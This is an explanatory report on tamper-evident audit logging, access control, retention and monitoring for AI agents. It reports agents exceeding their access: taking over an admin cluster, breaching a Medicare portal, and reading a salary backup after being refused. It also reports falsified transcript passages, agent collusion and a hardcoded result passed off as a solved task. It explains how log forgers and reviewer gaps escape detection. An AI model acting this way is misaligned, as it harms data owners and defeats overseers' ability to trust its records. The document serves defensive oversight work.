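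The table shows four records from agent A's run, with invented four-character hashes. Real hashes in the common SHA-256 format have 64 characters. After the run, someone changes the second record from "delete row 14" to "read row 14".

| i | Original record | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read budget_final.xlsx, version 31 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Delete row 14 | b94a | 03f7 |
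| 3 | Move minutes_may.docx to the archive | 5d20 | e86b |
| 4 | Move minutes_june.docx to the archive | f16c | 2a95 |

Ines recalculates the hashes from the first record onwards and compares them with the stored ones. The first hash matches but the second doesn't, so she knows that someone changed record 2 or its hash. She still needs another copy of the record to find out what it originally contained.

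A more careful forger would also replace the stored hashes with 03f7, e86b and 2a95. Computing these requires no secret, and the log is then internally consistent again. Ines can detect the change only if she has an earlier copy of the original last hash, f16c.

Deleting the newest records is even easier. If someone removes records 3 and 4, the log ends with record 2 and the hash b94a, both correct, so it looks exactly like the log of a run that stopped after two calls. Here too, a copy of f16c kept elsewhere would expose the deletion, because nothing in the shortened log produces that hash.

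Sharif's draft adds a closing record with a hash for the whole session and, ideally, the number of records. A log without this record is suspicious, but a crash can also leave it missing, and the draft calls for monitoring systems to add a substitute when that happens. Each session has its own chain, so deleting a whole session doesn't break any links in the others. Sharif recommends storing the session hashes in a separate append-only system, which would help with both problems.

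Schneier and Kelsey found a way to protect older entries even while the logging machine is offline. It starts with the same secret key as a trusted machine. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute a code, then replaces that key with its hash and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over after entry 4 finds only the key for entry 5. Nobody can reverse a hash, so the attacker can't produce a valid code for a changed entry 2, or for a false ending after it. The trusted machine can calculate all the keys and will detect the change, but only once the two machines are in contact again.

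### Merkle trees

To prove with a hash chain that record 2 belongs to a long log, the operator has to give Ines all the later records as well. With a million records this is slow, and it would show her a lot that doesn't concern her. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining the hashes in pairs. For the same four records, it works like this:

1. Hash each record separately, which gives a, b, c and d.
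2. Hash them in pairs: e = H(a ‖ b) and f = H(c ‖ d).
3. Hash the results to get the root, H(e ‖ f).

To prove that record 2 is in the log, the operator gives Ines the record and the hashes a and f. She hashes the record to get b, combines it with a to get e, and combines e with f to get the root. If the result matches a root she already holds, record 2 was in the log when the operator produced that root.

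*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that the length of the proof grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so doubling the size of the log adds only one hash. A log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes up about 640 bytes.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a log for cases where nobody trusts its operator. The prototype needed 3 kilobytes of data to prove that an event was in a log of 80 million, whereas a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. It could also prove that the current log began with an exact copy of an older version, so the operator couldn't change earlier entries between two audits without being detected. It handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, far more than agent A produces.

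These protections work only if someone requests the proofs. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the programs that add events send each new signed root directly to the auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. A company could have a program on another department's server request a proof every hour and raise an alarm if the check fails.

Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees on a large scale in its public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. According to IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, anyone can monitor the logs, and anyone who has seen a signed timestamp from a log can later demand proof that the certificate is in it. If the log's operator can't provide the proof, that is evidence of a fault or misconduct. Most agent logs are too sensitive to publish, but an operator can publish the Merkle root without the records.

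### Signatures, write-once storage and anchors

A digital signature shows which key holder approved a record or a root. If the gateway signs every record, the administrator of the log store can't change one without the gateway's key. The agent must not have access to the key either, since it could then sign any record. Signatures on individual records don't reveal that other records are missing, so a chain or a tree is still needed.

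These methods reveal changes afterwards but don't prevent them. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting a log. To prevent deletion, they recommend media that nobody can overwrite, such as a writable CD or a paper printout. Today an operator is more likely to use storage that blocks deletion of a file until a set date. Some products enforce this rule in software on ordinary disks, so an insider with full access to them may still be able to bypass it.

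An anchor is a copy of the latest hash or root held by someone outside the operator's control. One option is a timestamp authority, a service that signs a hash together with the current time. Sharif's draft has an optional field for such timestamps and recommends them starting at identity grade L3.

Organisations can also help protect each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines regularly record each other's latest hashes in their own logs, and Maniatis and Baker (2002), in *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement*, link the histories of services that don't trust each other. If Tomas's company and the company that runs the file store swapped hashes every hour, neither could rewrite last week's log without creating a mismatch with the hashes the other had saved.

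An anchor protects only the records that came before it. With hourly anchors, someone can rewrite up to the last hour of records without contradicting any anchor.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines most of these methods in one design. For each action, the software writes an event with eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- the policy checks
- any human approval
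- what actually ran
- the effects
- the sources the agent had read
- the versions of the code
- who delegated the task

It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid customers from logging it. The full content goes into a separate store, and the chain holds only its hash and basic details such as the time and the tool's name.

After every 100 events in the main tests, the software builds a Merkle tree and combines its root, M(t), with the result for the previous batch:

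R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))

It then publishes the 32-byte R(t) on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. Each result depends on the one before, so deleting a whole batch leaves a visible gap.

The overhead is small. In tests with 10,000 simulated events, the software took a median of 47.6 microseconds and used 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. For agent A's 40 calls, that would come to about 2 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes. About one event in 100 took some 30 milliseconds because the software closed a batch and signed the result, which it could do in the background. In a replay of 38 events from real coding agents, the delays were also far too short to matter next to a tool call.

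They then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. These are the shares of attacks that the checks detected:

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Write a second, consistent history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

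There were no false alarms. The chain by itself missed changes to the final record, because no later record depends on it. That is one position out of ten, so the 90% is weak evidence of how often a real attacker would fail. Anyone seriously trying to hide a deletion would recalculate the later hashes and roots. The last row covers that case, where only the anchor helped.

The researchers also tested how easily an investigator could search the log for the policy check on a destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant, while a search of the structured field returned only the relevant one. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the researchers planted the failure and wrote the search themselves. The improvement comes from the structured fields, which an operator can use without any of the cryptography.

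### The case for a blockchain

*Agent Flight Recorder* argues that every other kind of anchor requires the two sides in a dispute to have agreed in advance whom to trust. With a blockchain, anyone who has the record and its proof can check it. The paper compares five options:

| Anchor | What a reader has to trust | Prior agreement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The operator | Not applicable | None |
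| Signed summary | The signing key | On the signer | Negligible |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | On the log | Low |
| Timestamp authority | The authority | On the authority | Low |
| Blockchain | That the chain keeps running | None | Medium |

Cost is not a major obstacle. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the paper estimates $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of records without an anchor. Batches of 10 would reduce this to 10 seconds and cost $22.95 on the cheaper network. These estimates combine computation measured on a test network with assumed prices, which fluctuate.

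Anchoring by number of events can cause delays for small operators. Agent A's 40 calls don't fill a batch of 100, so they would have no anchor until other runs supplied the remaining 60 events. An operator should also close a batch after a fixed time, even if it isn't full.

The argument that a timestamp authority requires prior agreement seems overstated. An operator can choose a well-known authority by itself, and the other side only has to find it credible later, just as it would have to accept a blockchain. A blockchain requires arrangements too. The reader has to know which account belongs to the operator, and the paper suggests a signed statement for this. The operator must also keep the records and hand them over with their proofs, because the blockchain holds only hashes. An operator could delay publishing the hashes, so someone has to check that they appear on time.

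A blockchain has one advantage over a timestamp authority. A timestamp proves that a version of the log existed at a certain time, but not that it was the only version. A dishonest operator could have two versions stamped and later show whichever was more convenient. On a blockchain, both would be visible under the operator's account. A public transparency log can also expose the second version, as can sending every root directly to the other side.

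The researchers tested only a blockchain as the anchor, so their results don't show which of these options is best. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and accept that a transparency log or timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. Tomas and Ines work for the same company, so write-once storage and an hourly timestamp should be enough for them. A blockchain makes more sense for an operator whose agents act on systems belonging to many strangers.

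Anchors of any kind would have been useful in July. OpenAI assured Wijk and colleagues that the transcripts they received were unredacted, and they noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. If hashes had been anchored at the time, they could have checked whether anyone had changed those transcripts since.

### False and missing records

A hash chain protects whatever enters the log, including false records. If OpenAI had hashed and anchored the July transcripts as the harness wrote them, every check would have passed, even for the roughly 7% in which Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages.

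Wijk and colleagues saw no agent succeed in editing a transcript afterwards, but they could not rule it out. Anchors could have helped detect edits to the transcripts and to the message board, which OpenAI copied on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran the repository, so they could probably have edited old messages. An anchor from 13 July would have shown whether the messages up to that date had changed since.

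The early papers acknowledge this limit. Schneier and Kelsey write that once an attacker controls the logging machine, it will log whatever the attacker wants. In an email reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey warns that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious program could insert garbage into the log.

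Missing records are just as hard to detect. If the harness never sent an entry for call 12, which deleted row 14, the chain would run from call 11 to call 13 with valid hashes. The call numbers would reveal that gap, but an action that bypasses the harness gets no number, so its absence leaves no gap in the sequence.

*Agent Flight Recorder* suggests running the gateway in protected hardware that lets outsiders verify which software it is running. An operator could then no longer secretly switch off the recording. The researchers haven't built this yet, and they expect activity outside the protected hardware to still pose some risk.

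### Comparing independent records

The best check on a false or missing entry is a record from a system that the agent did not control. For row 14, Ines can compare the harness's log with the file store's service log:

| Harness's log | File store's service log | What Ines can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Delete row 14, completed | Version 32 saved with agent A's token | The records agree |
| Read row 14, completed | Version 32 saved with agent A's token | The harness's entry is probably false or incomplete |
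| No entry | Version 32 saved with agent A's token | An entry is missing, or someone else used the token |
| Delete row 14, completed | No new version | The edit never took effect, or the service log is incomplete |

She has to compare the logs in both directions. If she only looked up each harness entry in the service log, she would miss the third row, where the harness log has no entry. Software can do most of this automatically if both logs contain the run identifier.

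Two records are independent only if no single account can change both. Wijk and colleagues estimated in August that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, based on 100 July messages they tried to trace back to the transcripts. This was a valuable check for missing records, but both sets of records came from OpenAI, and agents had gained control of the system that stored one of them. Hugging Face's logs were outside OpenAI's control, but the agents had also compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

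For commands that affect only the agent's own machine, the second record is usually host telemetry, which should also go straight to separate storage. The chain of thought is harder to verify because no outside system has a second record of it. If agent A logs that it deleted row 14 because it thought the row was a duplicate, the file store's records can confirm the deletion but not the reason.

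## Who can inspect the record, and how long it is kept

To compare the harness's log with the file store's, Ines needs permission to read both. She has a good claim to the entry for row 14. But the same run also put salary figures into agent A's transcript, and the company has no reason to show her those. Other people will ask for parts of the record too, and their requests are easier to settle if the company has decided in advance who gets what. For the project folder, a reasonable division would be:

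| Reader | What they need | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| User (Tomas) | His instructions, the agent's changes, anything it did on his authority | Contents of files he can't open himself; other people's runs |
| Operating team | Errors, outcomes, response times, configuration versions | File contents and reasoning, unless a fault makes no sense without them |
| Security staff | Every attempt by every agent, with the account and connections involved | Passwords and tokens; file contents until they open a case |
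| Internal reviewer | The full record of a disputed or sampled run, including the reasoning | Runs outside the case |
| Affected third party (the supplier) | What happened to its data or systems, when, through which account, and what remains | Other parties' data; the rest of Tomas's task |
| Outside investigator | Complete originals on the question at issue, and a way to check that they are complete | Working credentials; unrelated customers' data |
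| Regulator | Evidence of whether the operator followed the rules, including who approved and who read what | Working credentials; unrelated personal data |

Security staff need brief information about every run, while an internal reviewer needs detailed information about a few runs. Ines is an affected party inside the company, so she should get what the supplier gets, plus Tomas's instruction, which explains what the agent was doing in the budget.

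### Roles, cases and a log of readers

Most organisations manage such rights through role-based access. An administrator gives permissions to a role, such as "security staff", and people have them while they hold that role. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), for example, describes its own evaluation platform, where researchers can view transcripts only from models they are authorised to access.

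Sorting transcripts by model suits an organisation that tests models. In a shared folder, a single transcript can include results from files with different access rights, so each result should keep the rights of its source file. Tomas could then read the results of calls 1 to 26 but not of call 27, which opened the backup with the salary file. The agent's reasoning is harder to divide, because the agent may repeat a salary in anything it writes after that call. The safest rule is to restrict the reasoning from call 27 to call 40 to people with access to Salaries, even though Tomas started the run. Ines can read the reasoning behind the deletion of row 14, because that was call 12.

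People without a standing role can get access through a case:

1. Ines reports the missing invoice, and the internal reviewer opens a case for budget_final.xlsx from Friday to Monday.
2. Software selects the entries about that file, including agent B's.
3. It removes any content that Ines couldn't open herself.
4. She receives a read-only view that expires after two weeks.
5. The log store records every entry she opens.

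That last record might read "5 October, 10:12, Ines, case 31, call 12, reasoning viewed". If salary figures start circulating in the office, the person responsible for Salaries can look up who opened call 27. The log of readers should also cover searches and exports, because a search can reveal that a name appears in a file even if nobody opens the entry. Nobody whose reading is logged should be able to edit the log.

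The trail also documents Tomas, including what he asks for and how late he works. A manager could use it to watch him, which is the kind of surveillance that Chappidi and colleagues warned about. Managers should therefore also need a case with a stated reason, and the log of readers would show whether they kept to that reason.

### Who can delete the log

The people who run the agents should not be able to delete the logs, since a log may show that they configured an agent badly. In Tomas's company, the operating team can start agents and change their settings. A log administrator in another department maintains the log store but can't start agents. Software deletes old records on a schedule, and both departments must approve any early deletion.

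Switching off logging, or cutting the retention period to one day, has much the same effect as deletion and needs the same two approvals. Granting access needs a check too, because a reviewer who can approve their own requests can read everything. A small company with a single IT administrator can't divide the work like this, but it could pay an outside service to store the logs and have a director give the second approval.

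### Redaction and sealed originals

People can understand what an agent did with a password without seeing it, but security staff may need to know whether two runs used the same one. The harness can replace each password with a code computed from the password and a secret key, so that the same password always produces the same code. A plain hash, which uses no key, is too weak for values that are easy to guess. If the log contained the hash of a salary, anyone who can read the log could hash every whole number from 20,000 to 200,000 and find the match within seconds.

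Personal data are different because an investigator may need the originals later, for example to warn the employees whose salaries agent A read. The company can keep an encrypted original that takes two people to open, and give readers a redacted version. It should label each gap with the kind of information removed, who removed it and why, so that readers can tell a redaction from a missing record.

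Redaction seems to conflict with the hash chains of the previous section, because removing a word changes the hash. The log store can avoid this by hashing each field of a record separately:

h(j) = H(s(j) ‖ f(j))

r = H(h(1) ‖ h(2) ‖ … ‖ h(n))

Here f(j) is field number j, s(j) is a long random string stored with that field, and r is the value that goes into the chain. To show Tomas call 27 without the salaries, the company gives him the time, target and outcome with their random strings, but only the hash of the result. He recalculates r and compares it with the value in the chain. If they match, nobody has changed the fields he can see, and the hidden field has the same hash as when the harness logged it. He can't guess the salaries from the hash because he doesn't have the result's random string. If the company later destroys the result and its random string but keeps the hash, the chain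 will still pass every check.

Pattern-matching software can mask card numbers and tokens fairly well. It would probably miss a sentence like "the director earns twice as much as the others" in agent A's reasoning, so reasoning needs restricted access as well as redaction.

### Agents as readers

Agent B might update the budget better if it knew what agent A had done on Friday, but it should not get agent A's transcript. The transcript could contain the salary figures and the observation that the March backup has a copy of them, which would give agent B a way around a restriction. A transcript can also contain passwords, or text that another agent might mistake for an instruction. An operator who opens a log store to every agent could end up maintaining something that works like OpenAI's message board.

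Agent B can get what it needs from the file store, which can show that agent A deleted row 14 in version 32. If one agent has to continue another's work, the harness can give it a short handover note with fixed fields, such as the files changed and the steps remaining.

Agents that review logs should work in isolation, with no network access and nowhere to write except their report. Isolation doesn't remove every risk. Wijk and colleagues warned that reading about agents that colluded might have made their own analysis agents more inclined to collude. They noticed no specific case of an analysis agent lying, but weren't confident they would have detected one.

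### The Medicare portal

An affected party outside the company can't open a case in the company's log, and may not know there is anything to ask about. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, was in this position. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

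A minister later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the sequence, in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
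| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. This is consistent with early morning on 19 June in Sydney, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco. Audit entries should always include the time zone.

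Twelve weeks passed between the access and the notice, including four after OpenAI had documented the incident. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had since learned it is better to inform people with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Services Australia could check its own logs, but until September it had no particular reason to look for an AI agent in them.

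The logs became useful after the notice, and on 18 September staff were still going through them to make sure the agent had done nothing beyond what OpenAI described. A good notice makes this check easy by giving exact times, the network addresses the agent used, every file it read or created, and a contact for the transcripts. OpenAI's email described the agent's actions, including a small test file it had created on the server, and offered supporting evidence. But because OpenAI sent it to a general inbox, the agency lost another day and a half.

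In September, ministers had said that the agents' visits to other government websites appeared normal. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state sites. It had also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. Kwon said real-time monitoring had since allowed OpenAI to report a further case to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. These figures come from OpenAI, and the government's own review was still under way. The government was also considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI said it would support.

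The tabled messages also show that an affected party may want secrecy. The agency's chief information security officer wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. His agency may have had good reasons, such as needing time to fix the portal, but the public can't rely on the two parties alone to decide when it learns of a breach.

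### How long to keep it

If agent A runs on an outside provider's model, its record exists in several copies that expire separately. The provider may keep the prompts and responses, the company has the harness's transcript, and the file store keeps old versions of the budget. The provider's retention period depends on the product and the contract, and the terms can change, so the company should save the terms that applied on the day of the run, along with the configuration version.

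Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to keep prompts and responses after processing them, often with exceptions such as suspected misuse. A break-in at the provider is then less likely to expose Tomas's instructions. But the company may hold the only copy, and if it deletes that copy, nobody can recover the run. The provider also can't search old runs for misconduct. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back through its own training and evaluation runs. If the agent had belonged to a customer with zero retention, only the customer could have searched those runs.

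Some copies disappear before anyone knows they are needed. If agent A had deleted row 14 on GitHub on Friday afternoon and the company relied on requesting session records afterwards, GitHub's 48-hour limit would have passed by the time Ines noticed on Monday.

Retention periods of a month or a quarter can also be too short. A portal log kept for 30 days would have lost the entries of 19 June before OpenAI documented the breach. Unless someone had stopped the deletion, a log kept for 90 days would have lost them on 17 September, and staff were still checking them on 18 September. OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, about eleven months before the hearing. Information Age puts the material at around 50 petabytes (50,000 terabytes) and the cost at more than $500,000 a day.

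The case against keeping everything is that a thief gets it all at once. If a company's agents complete 500 runs a day, keeping transcripts for 30 days means storing 15,000 of them, and keeping them for a year means 182,500. Many will contain personal data about people who never used an agent, like the employees in the salary file. The company can limit the damage by keeping the most revealing parts for less time or under tighter protection:

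| Part of the record | Possible period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entries for each call, without file contents | Two years | Small, and enough to show which systems an agent touched |
| File contents and reasoning | One year, with two people needed to open them after 90 days | Useful to investigators, but also to thieves |
| Host and network telemetry | Six months | Bulky, but may be the only sign of activity outside the harness |
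| Passwords and tokens | Never stored | A code is enough to match them |
| Log of readers | As long as the records it covers | Shows who could have leaked them |

These periods are a judgement, and the law may require longer ones for some systems. Keeping reasoning for one year would just cover a review as long as OpenAI's. A company whose agents handle only public information could keep everything longer, while one whose agents read medical files might delete contents after three months and accept losing some evidence.

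When someone reports an incident, the company has to suspend scheduled deletion of the relevant records. It should ask the provider and the file store to do the same that day, because suspending its own deletion doesn't protect their copies. Normal deletion resumes once the case is over. Write-once storage may not allow deletion of individual files, but the company can encrypt each month's contents with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends.

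### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

A company under outside investigation usually controls the record that investigators need. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators of AI models often get limited access, information and time, and propose a common way to describe levels of access.

In July, METR said investigators of agent misconduct should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident in the original environments, and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

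The terms that METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on 29 July were much narrower. The investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation covered seven questions, one of them added by OpenAI. It did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training or how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the deactivated main model, but they could ask for data, and they spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, though OpenAI covered the cost of the AI analysis.

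OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of the investigation, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 raw passages of agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the public version paraphrases some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators could still say whether the redactions mattered, and the published report opens with their statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

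Critics objected that the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI had so much control over the questions, the data and the text. OpenAI could also choose not to invite the investigators back, which gives them a reason to be gentle. Some critics want companies to give investigators the same access and editorial freedom that air-accident investigators have, by law if necessary.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this in the report. They write that they depend on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected judgement calls in the drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. They also praise OpenAI for being forthcoming and sharing more data when asked.

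The critics are right about the scope. The report's silence on OpenAI's safeguards is not reassuring, because the investigators had no mandate to examine them. The objection is weaker against the report's conclusions. The investigators read transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted, and they signed a statement about what was missing from the public version. The report also contains plenty that is embarrassing to OpenAI. Still, readers have to trust the investigators on the redactions, and the admission about judgement calls makes that harder.

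### Later agreements

Terms for outside access have changed quickly, and publication rights are a large part of the dispute. In METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), a review of safety tests on an OpenAI model, METR disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. Two more recent agreements give evaluators more freedom:

| Engagement | What the outsiders can see | Control over publication |
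|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, 2025 | The method and results of one set of tests | OpenAI reviews and approves the post |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Data that OpenAI supplies, on seven questions | OpenAI can redact non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors see them | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
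| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

The Anthropic terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have company hardware and office space, and Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. But evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need approval to publish. Reuters also reports experts' concern that the companies choose who reviews them.

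Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this and three parallel agreements but argues they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The agreements are short pilots without access to internal chat, and none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

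Interviews also depend on employees feeling free to talk. OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the METR and Redwood investigation, allegedly for sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers believe the real reason was their safety advocacy, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that the misconduct went further than sharing it with outsiders. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to explain a log to an investigator. Written rules on what staff may show outsiders would help, provided the company agrees to them before an incident.

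Even METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data. If Tomas's company used an Anthropic model for agent A, METR could not use that access to read the transcript of Friday's run. The company would have to provide its own copy, if it had kept one.

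## Reviewing records during normal operation

Nobody will read most of the records a company keeps. If the agents at Tomas's company complete 500 runs a day, a person who spent five minutes on each would need about 42 hours to review one day's runs. But somebody has to check records before anyone complains. Ines noticed that her invoice was missing, but without a review nobody would notice that agent A had read the salary file.

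The company therefore has to choose which records to read. It can draw random samples. It can also have software check every record against fixed rules and send the matches to an AI reviewer, which passes the most worrying ones to people.

### Random samples

A random sample doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what might go wrong, so it is the best way to estimate how common a problem is. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen runs and finds nothing, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its runs have a problem the reviewer would recognise.

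Random samples often miss rare cases. If 10 of 10,000 runs are bad, a sample of 100 runs has less than a 10% chance of including any of them, and a sample of 1,000 has a 65% chance.

A reviewer is more likely to find problems by also picking runs that look unusual. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests runs that ended in errors or came close to a length limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. Kirgis (2025), in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, describes such a shortcut from an automated analysis of 2,184 of 25,000 runs. An agent that had to reproduce a paper's results failed to process the file it needed and answered with a value it had written into its code.

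To save time, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* also recommends reading only the start and end of some transcripts, or about five turns on either side of an interesting moment. The choice of moment matters because a reviewer who read five calls on either side of agent A's first refusal, at call 21, would stop at call 26 and miss the agent opening the backup at call 27.

### Fixed rules

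A single-record rule checks each record by itself. For example, "Alert if an agent requests anything in Salaries" would catch calls 21 to 26 but not call 27, which opened an archive in the project folder. A sequence rule also checks earlier records. "Alert if an agent opens an archive after a refusal in the same run" would catch call 27, but it would also flag many agents that had a harmless request refused and later opened an archive of photos.

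Rules take very little computing power to run and always give the same answer for the same records, but they find only what their author thought of. The most useful ones describe something that should never happen. For example, an agent that is supposed to work offline should make no connections to the public internet, so a rule that flags them should produce few enough matches for a person to review every one.

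### Rules that choose what an AI reads

An AI reviewer can judge whether opening an archive made sense for the task, but having it judge every action is expensive. Zhang and colleagues tested a cheaper arrangement:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. Fixed rules check the action, alone and together with earlier records from the run. If no rule matches, the action goes ahead.
3. If a rule matches, an AI reviewer reads the task description, the agent's recent records and the rules that matched.
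4. The reviewer calls the action benign, suspicious or malicious and cites the records that support its verdict.
5. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run. The software then blocks the action and stops the agent.

They didn't write the final rules by hand. They started with a single rule that selected every action capable of changing something or sending information out. Over five rounds, another AI model revised the rules and the reviewer's instructions, and the software kept a revision only if it raised this score:

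J = TPR − FPR − λ · C/C₀

TPR is the share of harmful runs flagged, FPR is the share of harmless runs flagged, C is the average number of tokens used per run, and C₀ is that average at the start. With λ = 0.1, halving token use counted as much as catching another five of every hundred harmful runs.

The data came from OpenAgentSafety, a public collection of simulated office tasks in which colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded runs and kept only the 303 on which an AI judge agreed with an automatic check of the final result. They used about half to develop the system and tested it on the other 149, of which 81 were harmful and 68 harmless.

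| What the AI reviewer read | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | AI reviews per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions selected by the original rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions selected by the revised rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised rules cut the cost of review by 69% and halved the false alarms compared with reading everything, but they missed more harmful runs. The original rule selected nearly three times as many actions as the revised rules but led to far fewer detections, so the reviewer's instructions probably matter as much as which actions are selected.

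Ten of the harmful runs were caught only by the full review. In five of these, the revised rules never selected the action that showed the run was harmful. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which the benchmark had logged by page element number instead of button text, so the rules had no information about what the agent had clicked. A more informative record would have helped more than another rule. In the other five, the AI reviewer saw the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

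The detection rate is inflated because Zhang and colleagues counted it as an alarm when the AI provider's safety filter refused to process a run's records. Of the 59 harmful runs that the revised system flagged, 14 were flagged only because of such a refusal. Without those 14, the rate could be as low as 55.6%. In one case, the word "silently" in the task was enough to cause a refusal. Treating a refusal as an alarm is still sensible, but a person then has to read the run without an explanation from the AI.

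The false-alarm rate is even less certain, because 5.9% is only four of 68 runs. On a separate set of 33 harmless runs, the revised system flagged eight (24.2%). In two simulations with several agents, it flagged all 20 attacks and none of the 20 harmless runs, while using over 80% fewer tokens than a full review. Those simulations were probably an easier test, since Zhang and colleagues say future tests should include harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations.

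### 109 alerts for ten bad runs

More than half of the test runs were harmful. In an ordinary company, nearly all runs are harmless, and even a very accurate reviewer then produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the agents at Tomas's company complete 10,000 runs in twenty days, and 10 of them are bad. A reviewer catches 95% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

Real alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

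False alerts: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

Share of alerts that are real: 9.5 / 109.4 ≈ 8.7%

The reviewer raises about 109 alerts, of which 9 or 10 are real. That is five or six alerts a day, with a real one roughly every other day. One person could check them all, but after ten false alarms in a row it is tempting to close the next alert unread.

Catching more bad runs hardly changes this, while reducing false alarms changes it a lot:

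| Bad runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 100 | 9.0% |
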